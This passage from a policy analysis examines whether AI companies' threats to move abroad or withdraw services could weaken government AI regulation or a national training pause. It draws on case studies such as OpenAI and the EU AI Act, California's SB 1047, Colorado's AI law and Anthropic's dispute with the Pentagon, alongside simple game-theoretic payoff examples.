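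Austin held firm, and Mayor Steve Adler said that the city had "filled the gap" the companies left, though he was defending his own city's policy and is not a neutral source. The state, rather than the council or the voters, brought the companies back. On 29 May 2017, Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 100, which replaced local rules with a statewide permit. According to Next City, the law required annual background checks without fingerprints and charged each company $5,000 a year to operate anywhere in Texas. Uber and Lyft resumed service in Austin the same day.

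The withdrawal probably helped the bill, because it let supporters say that local rules had deprived Texans of a service. Abbott called the signing "a celebration of freedom and free enterprise", according to The Texas Tribune, and mentioned people in the Austin area in particular. But 40 other states already regulated ride-hailing at some level, according to Reason (2017). It seems unlikely that a similar withdrawal came before all of those laws, so Texas might well have passed one anyway.

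### What separates the cases

| | Bitcoin mining in China | Data centres in Singapore | Industry in the EU carbon market | Ride-hailing in Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How easily the business could move | Machines moved within months | Existing sites stayed, new ones could go elsewhere | Slowly, mostly through new investment | Almost at once |
| Did the government want the industry? | No | Yes, in limited amounts | Yes | Yes, on its own terms |
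| Could a higher government overrule it? | No | No | No | Yes |
| How much business left | A large part | Some new projects | Little that researchers could detect | All of Uber's and Lyft's |
| Did the restriction change because of exit? | No | Perhaps sooner, but with strict terms | Yes, before firms had left | Not by the city, but the state overrode it |

These cases are a poor sample because they are the famous ones. Newspapers give more coverage to companies that leave than to companies that threaten to leave and then stay. If 100 firms threatened to move and five did, a list of well-known departures would omit the other 95. It would also omit governments that gave way before a proposal became public. The cases can therefore show how exit works, but not how often a threat succeeds.

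The most striking contrast is between China and the EU. Miners left China in large numbers and got nothing for it, while European manufacturers mostly stayed and received billions of euros a year in excess compensation. Mining machines are much easier to move than chemical plants, so what the governments wanted explains this difference better than mobility does. Beijing thought that mining contributed little to the economy and was glad to see it leave. European governments feared losing industrial jobs and paid in advance to keep them. This is close to what Clark and colleagues would predict, since a government that needs a firm tends to accommodate it before the firm makes any threat.

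A federal AI pause in the United States would look more like the European case in this respect. The government wants the industry for its revenue and strategic value, so concessions could appear in the law from the start, as exemptions, high thresholds or compensation, without any company leaving. The Singapore case suggests that a government can want an industry without conceding much to it. Companies kept bidding for places there on increasingly demanding terms because they valued the location. The United States has a similar attraction in its customers, capital and chips, as long as companies believe the pause will end.

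Austin's experience is most directly relevant to a pause by a single state. If California halted large training runs, AI companies could suspend some services there and persuade the federal government to override the state, as Uber and Lyft persuaded Texas to override Austin. No higher government could override a federal pause, but companies could still hope that a president who opposed it would enforce it weakly, much as some local governments in China seem to have tolerated the miners.

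## Threats AI companies have made, and what followed

Several AI companies have talked of leaving over policies other than a pause, or had others do so for them. Leaving can mean ending sales in a place, moving headquarters within the same country, or developing frontier models abroad. OpenAI could stop selling in Europe and still train models in Texas, and federal law would still apply to it if it moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin. To escape a national pause, a company has to move frontier development to another country, and none of the companies in the table did that.

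| Dispute | What might have left | Kind of statement | What the company did | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2023 | OpenAI's services in the EU | Conditional threat | Withdrew it within two days | Later passed a law that was lighter on the disputed point |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Engineers and founders | Warning about other people | Stayed | The governor vetoed the bill |
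| US electricity supply, 2025 | Work by American AI developers | Warning | Stayed | Promised faster permits |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | OpenAI's headquarters | Reported private discussion | Denied any plan to leave, and stayed | Approved the restructuring, with conditions |
| British energy prices and copyright, 2026 | A planned data centre | Business decision, perhaps also pressure | Put the project on hold | Promised better conditions for investment |
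| Colorado's AI law, 2024–26 | Headquarters and jobs | Warnings and threats from many firms | Palantir moved to Miami | Lawmakers introduced a narrower replacement |
| Pentagon's demands on Anthropic, 2026 | Offices and a share listing | Refusal to comply | Stayed and went to court | Labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk |

### OpenAI and the European market

In May 2023, the European Union's draft AI Act might have put large models such as GPT-4 in a "high risk" category with extra safety requirements. On 24 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that he also promised to try to comply and said there were technical limits to what was possible. The officials responsible for the draft had good reason to hear a threat,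 because Altman had been meeting them and had many criticisms of the draft, though taken literally he was predicting that OpenAI might be unable to obey the law.

Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, replied the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", according to Malay Mail (2023). The Decoder (2023) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, also refused to be blackmailed. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave", which DW (2023) called a U-turn.

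Altman's threat was never very credible. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI would obviously not give up a market of more than 500 million people to Google. OpenAI had also just changed its privacy practices to get back into the Italian market. It had blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it at the end of March to stop processing Italians' data, and it returned about a month later.

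OpenAI still got much of what it wanted. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, does not treat a general-purpose model as high risk merely because it is large. General-purpose models have their own, lighter set of duties, with stricter ones for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Sanders and Casar later chose the same threshold for their pause.

The threat is a poor explanation for this change. In the same week, Altman told Reuters he had heard that the draft was already "going to get pulled back", so he expected a softer law however officials responded to his threat. He then withdrew the threat, and negotiations continued for months, during which France and Germany argued for lighter rules, partly to protect their own developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. OpenAI had also used ordinary lobbying, arguing that general-purpose systems are not inherently high risk.

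A company that stopped selling in the United States during an American pause would lose the revenue from its existing models there and still be unable to train large ones. Its only reason to leave would be to pressure the government. This would be a capital strike in which customers lose a service instead of workers losing jobs.

### Leaving California

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety protocols, which the state's attorney general could enforce. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August 2024 that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The company did not say that it would leave. It also quoted a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models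 in the state.

As Wiener pointed out in reply, incorporating elsewhere would have achieved little, because the bill covered companies that did business in California wherever they had their headquarters. OpenAI mainly asked for the federal government to regulate frontier models instead of the states. That would have taken the decision away from California without any company having to move, much as the Texas legislature took ride-hailing rules away from Austin.

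The legislature passed the bill a week after the letter, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he clearly had the industry's location in mind. But Lofgren had written to Wiener two weeks before OpenAI did, and other members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had already urged a veto. OpenAI cited both in its letter. Because powerful Democrats had already joined the campaign against the bill, OpenAI's warning probably made little difference.

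A year later OpenAI had a more direct dispute with the state. It had begun as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Around $19 billion of funding depended on the change, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could object because his office supervises charities.

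In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if regulators blocked the plan. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) quotes the company as saying it was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave." Altman later wrote that he had told Bonta OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. A leak would have let executives worry officials without openly making a threat, but the source could equally have been an employee who disliked the idea.

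Moving to another state would not by itself have ended Bonta's review of OpenAI, because his powers extend to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

Bonta settled the matter at the end of October. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company keeps its headquarters in the state as far as its directors' legal duties allow, and must give at least 21 days' notice before approving a move. It also accepted safety conditions, including a committee of the nonprofit's board that can halt a model's release. The agreement does not restrict where OpenAI trains its models, and the company was already building its huge site in Texas.

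The agreement is some evidence that OpenAI's location mattered to officials. It describes thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to California. According to the text, OpenAI is "now able to expand its footprint" there because of the agreement, which ties investment to approval, as Lindblom would have expected.

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, so that state's attorney general reviewed the same plan. She announced on 28 October that she had no objection and had secured safety commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A threat to leave California can't easily explain her decision. The comparison between the states is imperfect, because the two attorneys general had written to OpenAI jointly in September and Delaware has its own fears about companies incorporating elsewhere.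 Bonta had also faced heavy lobbying, as Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) notes.

The reported talk of leaving also didn't stop California from regulating AI. Three weeks after the *Journal*'s story, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It is a lighter law than SB 1047, so California may have reduced what it asked of the industry.

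### Colorado's missing companies

Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems in important decisions such as hiring and health care. By 2026, more than 300 business leaders were arguing that regulation was pushing companies out of the state. PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026) cites a chamber of commerce report that found Colorado had lost workers linked to 98 companies since 2019.

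That figure is weak evidence against the AI law. The count averages about 14 companies a year, starts five years before the law passed, and includes companies that considered Colorado but chose another state. It also leaves out arrivals. Governor Jared Polis said far more companies were moving in than leaving, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, is the best-known company to have left Colorado. It moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in early 2026, and had named Colorado's AI law as a possible burden in its securities filings. But companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the mention does not show why Palantir moved. The law applies to companies that do business in Colorado, so moving to Miami would not necessarily exempt Palantir. The company had moved to Denver from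 California only in 2020, which suggests that it finds moving its headquarters fairly easy.

The most direct threat came from Blake Scholl, the head of the aircraft developer Boom Supersonic. He said that Texas and North Carolina would love to have his company and added, "We might leave." He was complaining about regulatory delays more broadly, and his company doesn't develop frontier AI. Brianna Titone, a state representative who co-sponsored the law, dismissed the relocation threats as "a scare tactic".

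In spring 2026 lawmakers introduced Senate Bill 189, which would replace the law with a narrower one and delay it further. By then Elon Musk's company xAI had sued Colorado, the US Justice Department had joined the suit, and Polis had said he generally agreed with the White House's wish to override state AI laws. That pressure would have given lawmakers reason to rewrite the law even if nobody had mentioned leaving.

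### OpenAI's British data centre

OpenAI's British project is different because it was still only a plan when the company decided not to build it. OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. *Introducing Stargate UK* committed OpenAI only to "explore" taking up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, perhaps rising to 31,000. Even 31,000 is less than a third of the number at OpenAI's Abilene site at the end of 2025, so the project would not have made Britain a centre of frontier training.

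OpenAI put its UK Stargate project on hold on 9 April 2026. It promised to proceed when there were "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy", according to The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026). The government replied that it was working to create such conditions and was still talking to OpenAI. A Conservative spokesman cited the decision as proof that the government had neglected the basics of attracting investment.

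The complaint about energy was genuine. Industrial electricity costs roughly four times as much in Britain as in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026). If the extra cost in the Carnegie model rises in proportion to the price, paying four times as much would add about $1.3 billion to the lifetime cost of a 100-megawatt data centre. For the existing 35 megawatts at Cobalt Park, the main site, it would add around $460 million. Microsoft also left a British data-centre project in October because of delays in getting electricity (Patrizio, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, 2026).

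The complaint about regulation, which mainly concerned copyright, is harder to connect to a data centre. The government had planned to let AI developers train on copyrighted works, but backed away in March after protests from musicians and other artists. A developer can train a model in another country and only run it in Britain, so British rules on training data have little effect on whether such a site makes money. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* quotes Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, who called the complaint "laughable" because other European countries have similar copyright issues. If OpenAI was trying to win a concession, it was most likely on copyright.

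But OpenAI was also cutting back elsewhere. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) links the decision to an effort to cut spending before a share listing. OpenAI and Oracle had reportedly dropped another plan the month before, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*. Bill McCluggage, a former British government technology official, told Computer Weekly that the company might have wanted to press for clearer policy, but he thought it was mostly being prudent. That seems right, because a company that wanted only to put pressure on Britain would have had no reason to cut its plans elsewhere.

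OpenAI also gave up very little. Nobody had applied for planning permission for the project at Cobalt Park, and OpenAI had apparently never visited the site. The government had claimed $39 billion of investment for the region, but $26 billion of that was an estimate of what the equipment would be worth if a site used all of its available 1.1 gigawatts (Дорошенко, *OpenAI та Nvidia відмовляються від Stargate UK*). No company had promised the money. A government that announces such figures gives companies leverage, because they can cancel and lose almost nothing while ministers appear to have lost billions.

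Nscale has since invested €695 million in Portugal, but that investment is to supply chips to Microsoft, so OpenAI's project did not simply move there. Britain has kept trying to attract the industry. In November 2026 its growth minister said data-centre building would continue as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

### Anthropic's warning about electricity

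Anthropic has warned that AI development could move abroad, the kind of exit that matters most for a pause. In a March 2025 submission to the White House's science office, Anthropic (2025) wrote that without more electricity, American developers "may be forced to relocate operations overseas or postpone crucial R&D activities". The company expected training a single frontier model to take about five gigawatts by 2027, and asked the government to aim for 50 new gigawatts for the AI industry by then.

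This was more a warning than a threat. Anthropic described relocation as a danger to the United States, because foreign powers might steal the models or cut off access to them. In the same document, it asked for stricter controls on exports of chips and some model weights. It also wanted any country at high risk of chip smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies. These controls would make it harder for Anthropic to relocate, so it probably wasn't planning to leave or trying to make officials think it was.

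In July 2025 the White House published a plan that promised faster permits for data centres and power projects. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the promise and repeated the warning. Anthropic had less success on export controls. It wanted to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which the government had just decided to allow again.

Anthropic got faster permits after tying them to relocation, but that may not be why officials acted. The administration had wanted to expand the energy supply since taking office, as Anthropic acknowledged in its submission. In the other case, officials ignored Anthropic. The company continued to rely on American data centres, including Amazon's site in Indiana.

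### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic had a much stronger reason to consider leaving. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused any restrictions. Fortune's *In its fight with the Pentagon Anthropic confronts one of the biggest* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to make the company supply a version without limits by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law designed for directing factories in wartime. Amodei replied that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Rejects Latest Pentagon Offer, Escalating AI Feud* (2026). The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

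The British government soon tried to use the US defence dispute to persuade Anthropic to expand in Britain. Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (2026) describes proposals that ranged from a bigger London office to a second share listing there. The prime minister's office supported them, and officials planned to present them to Amodei in late May, according to National Technology's *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute*. AI News reports that Anthropic already had around 200 employees in Britain. But someone familiar with the discussions thought a second listing was unlikely, according to PYMNTS.

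The office and share listing that Britain proposed would not have given Anthropic anywhere to train its models. Four days after Reuters reported the proposals, OpenAI put its British data centre on hold, partly because of electricity prices.

Anthropic stayed in the United States and applied to list its shares there. It has taken more office space in London, but this is poor evidence of a plan to leave, because OpenAI and Google have also been expanding there and neither had the same dispute. Anthropic also did not move its frontier development after June, when export controls on its models gave it a second grievance.

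Anthropic fought in court instead. In August a federal court in California found that one of the government's designations was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld another designation, made under a different law. In Clark and colleagues' terms, Anthropic objected but did not exit, and objecting had not yet won the change it wanted.

The possibility of people leaving may have affected Anthropic more than the government. Fortune reports that some commentators expected employees to resign if Anthropic gave in to Hegseth. If its leaders expected this too, they had a reason to resist the government, but nothing suggests that the Pentagon feared losing the company to Britain.

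The dispute shows that a serious grievance and a friendly foreign government are not enough to make a frontier company leave. But it is only a partial test of how companies would act under a pause. Anthropic could still train larger models and sell to most of its customers, so it had much more reason to stay than a company under a long halt on training would. The British proposals were also modest, and countries with more electricity might make better offers during a pause. On the other hand, Redwood Research expects the US government to react much more harshly to a departure than it did to this dispute, and the president has legal powers to block one. A company that had watched the government punish Anthropic over contract terms would have good reason to expect a harsh reaction.

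### Whether the statements changed policy

In five of the seven disputes, policy moved at least partly in the direction the companies wanted. The exceptions were the Pentagon dispute and, so far, the one in Britain. This count overstates the effect of threats, because it includes changes that would have happened without them.

Suppose that companies threaten to leave over 100 policies and governments soften 75 of them. If governments would have softened 60 anyway because of lobbying, lawsuits or second thoughts, the threats changed only 15 of the 75. The 60 is hypothetical, but the real proportion is probably high, because companies tend to threaten to leave over policies that already have many opponents. SB 1047 and Colorado's law both had powerful critics in government, and Altman expected the EU to soften its draft when he made his threat.

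The public record could also make threats look weaker than they are, because it leaves out private warnings and the proposals that ministers dropped after hearing them. OpenAI's discussions about leaving California became public only because a newspaper reported them, and other companies may have had similar discussions that nobody leaked.

Evidence about moves abroad is especially limited. Only Anthropic's two episodes raised the possibility of an American company taking its work to another country, and Anthropic did not announce a plan to leave in either. Even if both had been real decisions, each with an independent 50% chance of departure, there would have been a 25% chance of the company staying both times. The fact that no company has left is therefore weak evidence about what one would do under a long pause.

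The best evidence that a threat mattered would be government memos and dated drafts showing that officials estimated what a company's departure would cost and then rewrote a particular clause. Newsom's remark about California's 32 leading companies is much weaker evidence, because a governor who had never received a threat could have written it.

Researchers could also look at what happens when a threat disappears. If fear of losing a company had softened a rule, officials should be more willing to tighten it once the company has promised to stay. Altman withdrew his threat to the EU within two days, and the final law still changed in the direction he wanted, which suggests that something else was responsible. Or researchers could compare governments that faced the same lobbying when only one had reason to fear the company would leave. California and Delaware come close, but their attorneys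 general were working together.

Leases or orders for foreign chips would show that a company's threat was serious, but not that it changed anyone's mind. To establish that, researchers would need to know what officials knew and when. If OpenAI ever decided to leave California, its agreement with the state would provide part of that information, because the company must give the attorney general 21 days' notice with all the material facts. A federal pause could require similar notice before a company moved its training abroad, although 21 days would give officials little time to respond.

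## What makes a government give way or hold firm

The same threat can move some governments but not others, depending partly on how much they need the company, what other governments will do, whether the companies agree with one another, and how closely voters are watching.

### Competition between governments

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI rules as a game between governments and companies. In the one-country version, the government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply with the rules or evade them, with some possibly evading rules that others obey. The government can tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. Companies can also withdraw from the market. They are more likely to comply when evasion would cost them more than obeying, or when they fear tougher rules later.

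An American company that trained a forbidden model in Abu Dhabi and sold it in the United States would be evading the pause. If the government allowed this, it would be relaxing the pause without changing the law.

When several countries are involved, governments also compete for developers and investment, and companies can play them off against one another. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results of this competition, which would affect a national pause in different ways.

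| Result | What happens | Effect on a national pause |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Governments set their own rules and accept some evasion | Companies can train wherever it is legal |
| Harmonisation | Governments agree on common rules | Companies have few places to go |
| One country's rules spread | Companies adopt the strictest standard everywhere | Little, unless the country also bars forbidden models from its market |
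| Fragmentation | Each government insists on its own system, whatever the cost | Companies can leave, but may struggle to serve the home market from abroad |

The third result is often called the Brussels effect. When the European Union required USB-C chargers, Apple switched to them worldwide, because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. A halt on training offers no such saving, so a company that can't train a model in Texas has no reason to stop training in London.

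Lancieri and colleagues consider both global harmonisation and a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term. They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments keep control of things like computing infrastructure and cooperate selectively, mostly with allies. If they are right, few governments would copy an American pause, but a company that moved abroad could lose easy access to American customers. The model doesn't quantify these effects, so we can't tell from it which would be larger.

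Competition can stop governments from pausing at all. Suppose two countries could host frontier AI. If neither pauses, each gets 0, and if both pause, each gains 30 in safety. If only one pauses, each gains 10 in safety, but business worth 25 moves from the country that paused to the other, leaving them with −15 and 35 respectively. Each country does better by not pausing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 30.

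Now suppose that export controls keep most companies at home, and the business that leaves is worth only 5. A country that pauses alone gets 5, and a country that stays out while the other pauses gets 15. Each country now does better by pausing, whatever the other does, so blocking departures protects the pause even if the two governments never negotiate.

### The rival-state argument

Stopping companies from leaving doesn't help if the government is worried about a rival that already has its own AI companies. According to the rival-state argument, an American pause would give China the lead even if no company moved. In the example, if a strategic lead worth 20 passes to the country that doesn't pause, the payoffs return to what they were when companies could leave freely.

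| Situation when only one country pauses | Country that pauses | Country that does not | Better choice for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies can leave freely | −15 | 35 | Don't pause |
| The government blocks most departures | 5 | 15 | Pause |
| It blocks most departures, but the lead passes to the rival | −15 | 35 | Don't pause |

The rival-state argument resembles an exit threat because both are predictions that the restricted work will continue elsewhere, to the disadvantage of the country that paused. But an exit threat is about a company's own plans, so officials can look for evidence such as foreign leases and chip orders. Because the rival-state argument is about what China will do, a company can make it without having to carry anything out, give anything up or risk retaliation. Officials can also believe it without hearing it from any company.

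*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules to win the AI race and plans to restore them once it is ahead. Companies and officials both promote this policy. In 2023, Amodei told Congress that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries. China may have acted on similar reasoning that year when it dropped a plan to require licences for all generative AI services, though it kept strict rules on content.

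Abiri argues that the policy makes sense only if three assumptions are all true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow development enough to matter, and getting there first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. He rejects all three. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in 2024, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Methods spread quickly through open models and researchers who change jobs. He also thinks clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. He thinks a race would spread the ability to make biological weapons and end with systems that nobody can control.

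Abiri writes about safety rules in general, and parts of the critique are weaker when applied to a pause. A halt on training slows development by design, so the second assumption is true. The evidence that leads are short supports both sides, because a lead of only months is worth less but is also easier to lose during a pause. The main remaining dispute is whether being first would make a country safer.

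A good reply to Abiri starts with Anthropic's argument that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Test scores can hide such a lead, because they bunch together as models approach full marks. Short leads may also matter more than they did in 2024. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help build their successors. If AI made the leader's research four times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth two years of progress at the old speed.

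But this reply is a better argument for chip controls than against a pause, because a country with a large and lasting lead in compute can give up some of that lead for safety. Amodei defends a slowdown on these grounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises him as saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

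How quickly a pause would use up the American lead also depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American progress. *America First*, a newsletter post, speculates that foreign developers build partly on what American models have made public. Let L be the American lead in months, T the length of a complete halt in months, and f the share of China's progress that depends on new American models. The lead at the end of the halt is L − (1 − f)T. An eight-month lead would last eight months if f is zero and sixteen months if f is one half. The post proposes measuring f, which would be more useful to a government than another general warning about China.

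The value of the lead is just as uncertain. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A small advantage in frontier models does not automatically lead to military domination, because factories, energy and alliances matter too. In the example, if the lead were worth 4 instead of 20, pausing alone would be worth 1, and each country would still do better by pausing.

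An agreement with China would answer the argument more directly, but chip controls may make one harder to reach. Amodei's September essay called for both an agreement and chip controls. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry responded with hostility. A Chinese technology analyst told the state-run newspaper Global Times that the essay contradicted itself. The two governments have still cooperated to some extent. Amodei notes that the White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

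### The executive order of May 2026

On 21 May 2026, President Trump indefinitely postponed an executive order on AI while technology executives were travelling to Washington for the signing. The order would have created a voluntary scheme for companies to submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). Officials had negotiated the text for weeks, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the scheme.

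David Sacks, an investor who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, called the president that Thursday to object. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that.

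The calls were a very direct use of instrumental power. Kahn mentions no threat to leave or to cut investment. Personal lobbying can explain the sudden change, but the country's dependence on AI companies can't, because it was the same on Thursday as it had been earlier in the week, when the order was about to go ahead.

Structural power may still help explain why the lobbying worked. The callers could appeal to Trump's existing worry about falling behind China. Asking him to scrap the order because it would inconvenience Meta would probably have had less effect. But this is a weak form of structural power, since officials with the same worry had spent weeks preparing the order. If dependence alone had been decisive, they would probably have dropped it much sooner.

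The episode is also limited evidence about a pause. The order would not have stopped any training, and Trump lost little by giving it up. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that by 10 June Amodei wanted Trump's AI order to go further and make testing compulsory, so Trump may have signed some version soon after giving it up. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's models. The administration had given way over voluntary tests, but it was still willing to disrupt a leading company when it saw a security risk.

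### When companies disagree

In September 2026, the industry split over Amodei's call for a slower pace. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella joined Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in backing the call. Zuckerberg replied that competition would push companies to make their models safe, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

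A split like this weakens a collective threat to leave, because the companies that stay can take over much of a departing rival's business. Suppose five equal companies are each worth 20 to the government. If one leaves and the other four replace three-quarters of what it provided, the government loses 5. If all five leave, it loses 100. The joint threat is therefore twenty times as serious as a threat from one company. Under a pause, the remaining companies could take over a rival's customers, but not the training that the pause forbids.

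Disagreement between companies also helps officials judge their claims. If one chief executive says that a limit would ruin the industry and a close competitor says it is bearable, ministers have a reason to doubt the first. However, a company can publicly support a limit without giving anything up. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out on 16 September that nobody had named a model that would arrive later because of the slowdown. Anthropic's delay two months later was stronger evidence because the company had to make a sacrifice.

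Division among AI companies weakens their lobbying much less than it weakens a threat of mass departure. In May, three opponents of the testing order got their way with phone calls, although two of the leading AI companies supported the order. Woll's study of the bank rescues even found that disunity could help an industry, but in that case the governments needed the banks to act together, whereas a threat of mass departure works only if the companies can act together.

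Trump rejected the September proposal within days. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump saw AI mainly as a contest with China, and that he and his allies dismissed the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. It would be odd to say he gave way to frontier companies, since several of the largest had asked him to do the opposite. Nvidia and Meta agreed with him, but his remarks are also consistent with a government that believes the rival-state argument for its own reasons.

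The companies might be more united against a pause than they are on slowing down. In September, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits with their governments' help, alongside efforts to coordinate with authoritarian governments. So he would accept a slowdown before China agreed to one, provided the United States kept its lead. But he opposes a full halt, and if a government ordered one alone, he could make much the same argument about China as Sacks.

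OpenAI takes a similar position. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman has said pacing doesn't mean stopping, while the company's head of global affairs promised to support international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop". Such companies would probably resist a national pause less if it also covered their rivals. Fudan University reports Anthropic's view that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. A binding rule would at least coordinate a pause among laboratories within the United States.

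### Public attention

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper argues that business wins most often when voters aren't paying attention. The book examines rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about these rules, and politicians relied on managers' expertise, so managers usually got what they wanted. Once voters do care about an issue, politicians have more to gain by defying business.

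The May order fits this pattern. It was a technical scheme for voluntary testing, and its opponents stopped it with private calls. A pause would be much harder to cancel quietly, but Congress or an agency could still weaken it in small technical steps that few voters would notice.

Polls suggest many Americans would be open to restrictions. The R Street Institute, a think tank, cites a Pew poll in which 57% rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25% rated its benefits as high. Kahn reports a May 2026 poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In it, 79% wanted the government to test models before release, and 87% wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter calling for powerful models to require approval.

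These figures are weak evidence of support for a pause. Testing a model before release is much milder than forbidding companies to train it, and people often like a safety rule until they hear its drawbacks. Someone who supports testing may also care far more about prices or health care when voting. A better poll would ask whether people still supported a pause if it meant slower growth, or if China refused to join.

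Attention to AI risk seems to have grown. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies, in a post, of gambling with people's lives. The post had 172 million views by the time *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced it. Views don't measure agreement, though, and many probably came from people who can't vote in American elections. Attention can also fade, much as Block expected business to regain its veto once an emergency had passed.

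Public attention doesn't always help the government, either. The loud campaigns against the Australian mining tax and the PVC ban in Hesse worked because people feared for jobs. So Culpepper's argument favours a pause only if voters are thinking more about the danger than about what they lose from the pause. But Kahn notes that many Americans oppose having data centres built nearby, so a government might lose fewer votes over a cancelled data centre than over a cancelled car factory.

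### What a concession could look like

A government under pressure could shorten the pause, raise the threshold for forbidden training runs, compensate the companies or repeal the pause. Only some of these concessions would remove a company's reason to leave.

Shortening the pause can work well. In the earlier example, a company gained $15 billion by leaving during a five-year pause but only broke even if the pause lasted three years and nine months. Cutting fifteen months would therefore be enough to keep it at home, and the restriction would still apply in full until the pause ended. Even a larger cut would preserve some of the safety benefit, since Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. But companies that won one cut would have a reason to press for another.

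A higher threshold is less useful against threats from the largest developers. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, a site as large as OpenAI's in Abilene would reach 10^25 operations in just over a day and 10^26 in under twelve days. Raising the threshold tenfold would help smaller developers, but a frontier company would soon reach it too. To remove such a company's reason to leave, the government might have to set the threshold so high that the pause stopped very little.

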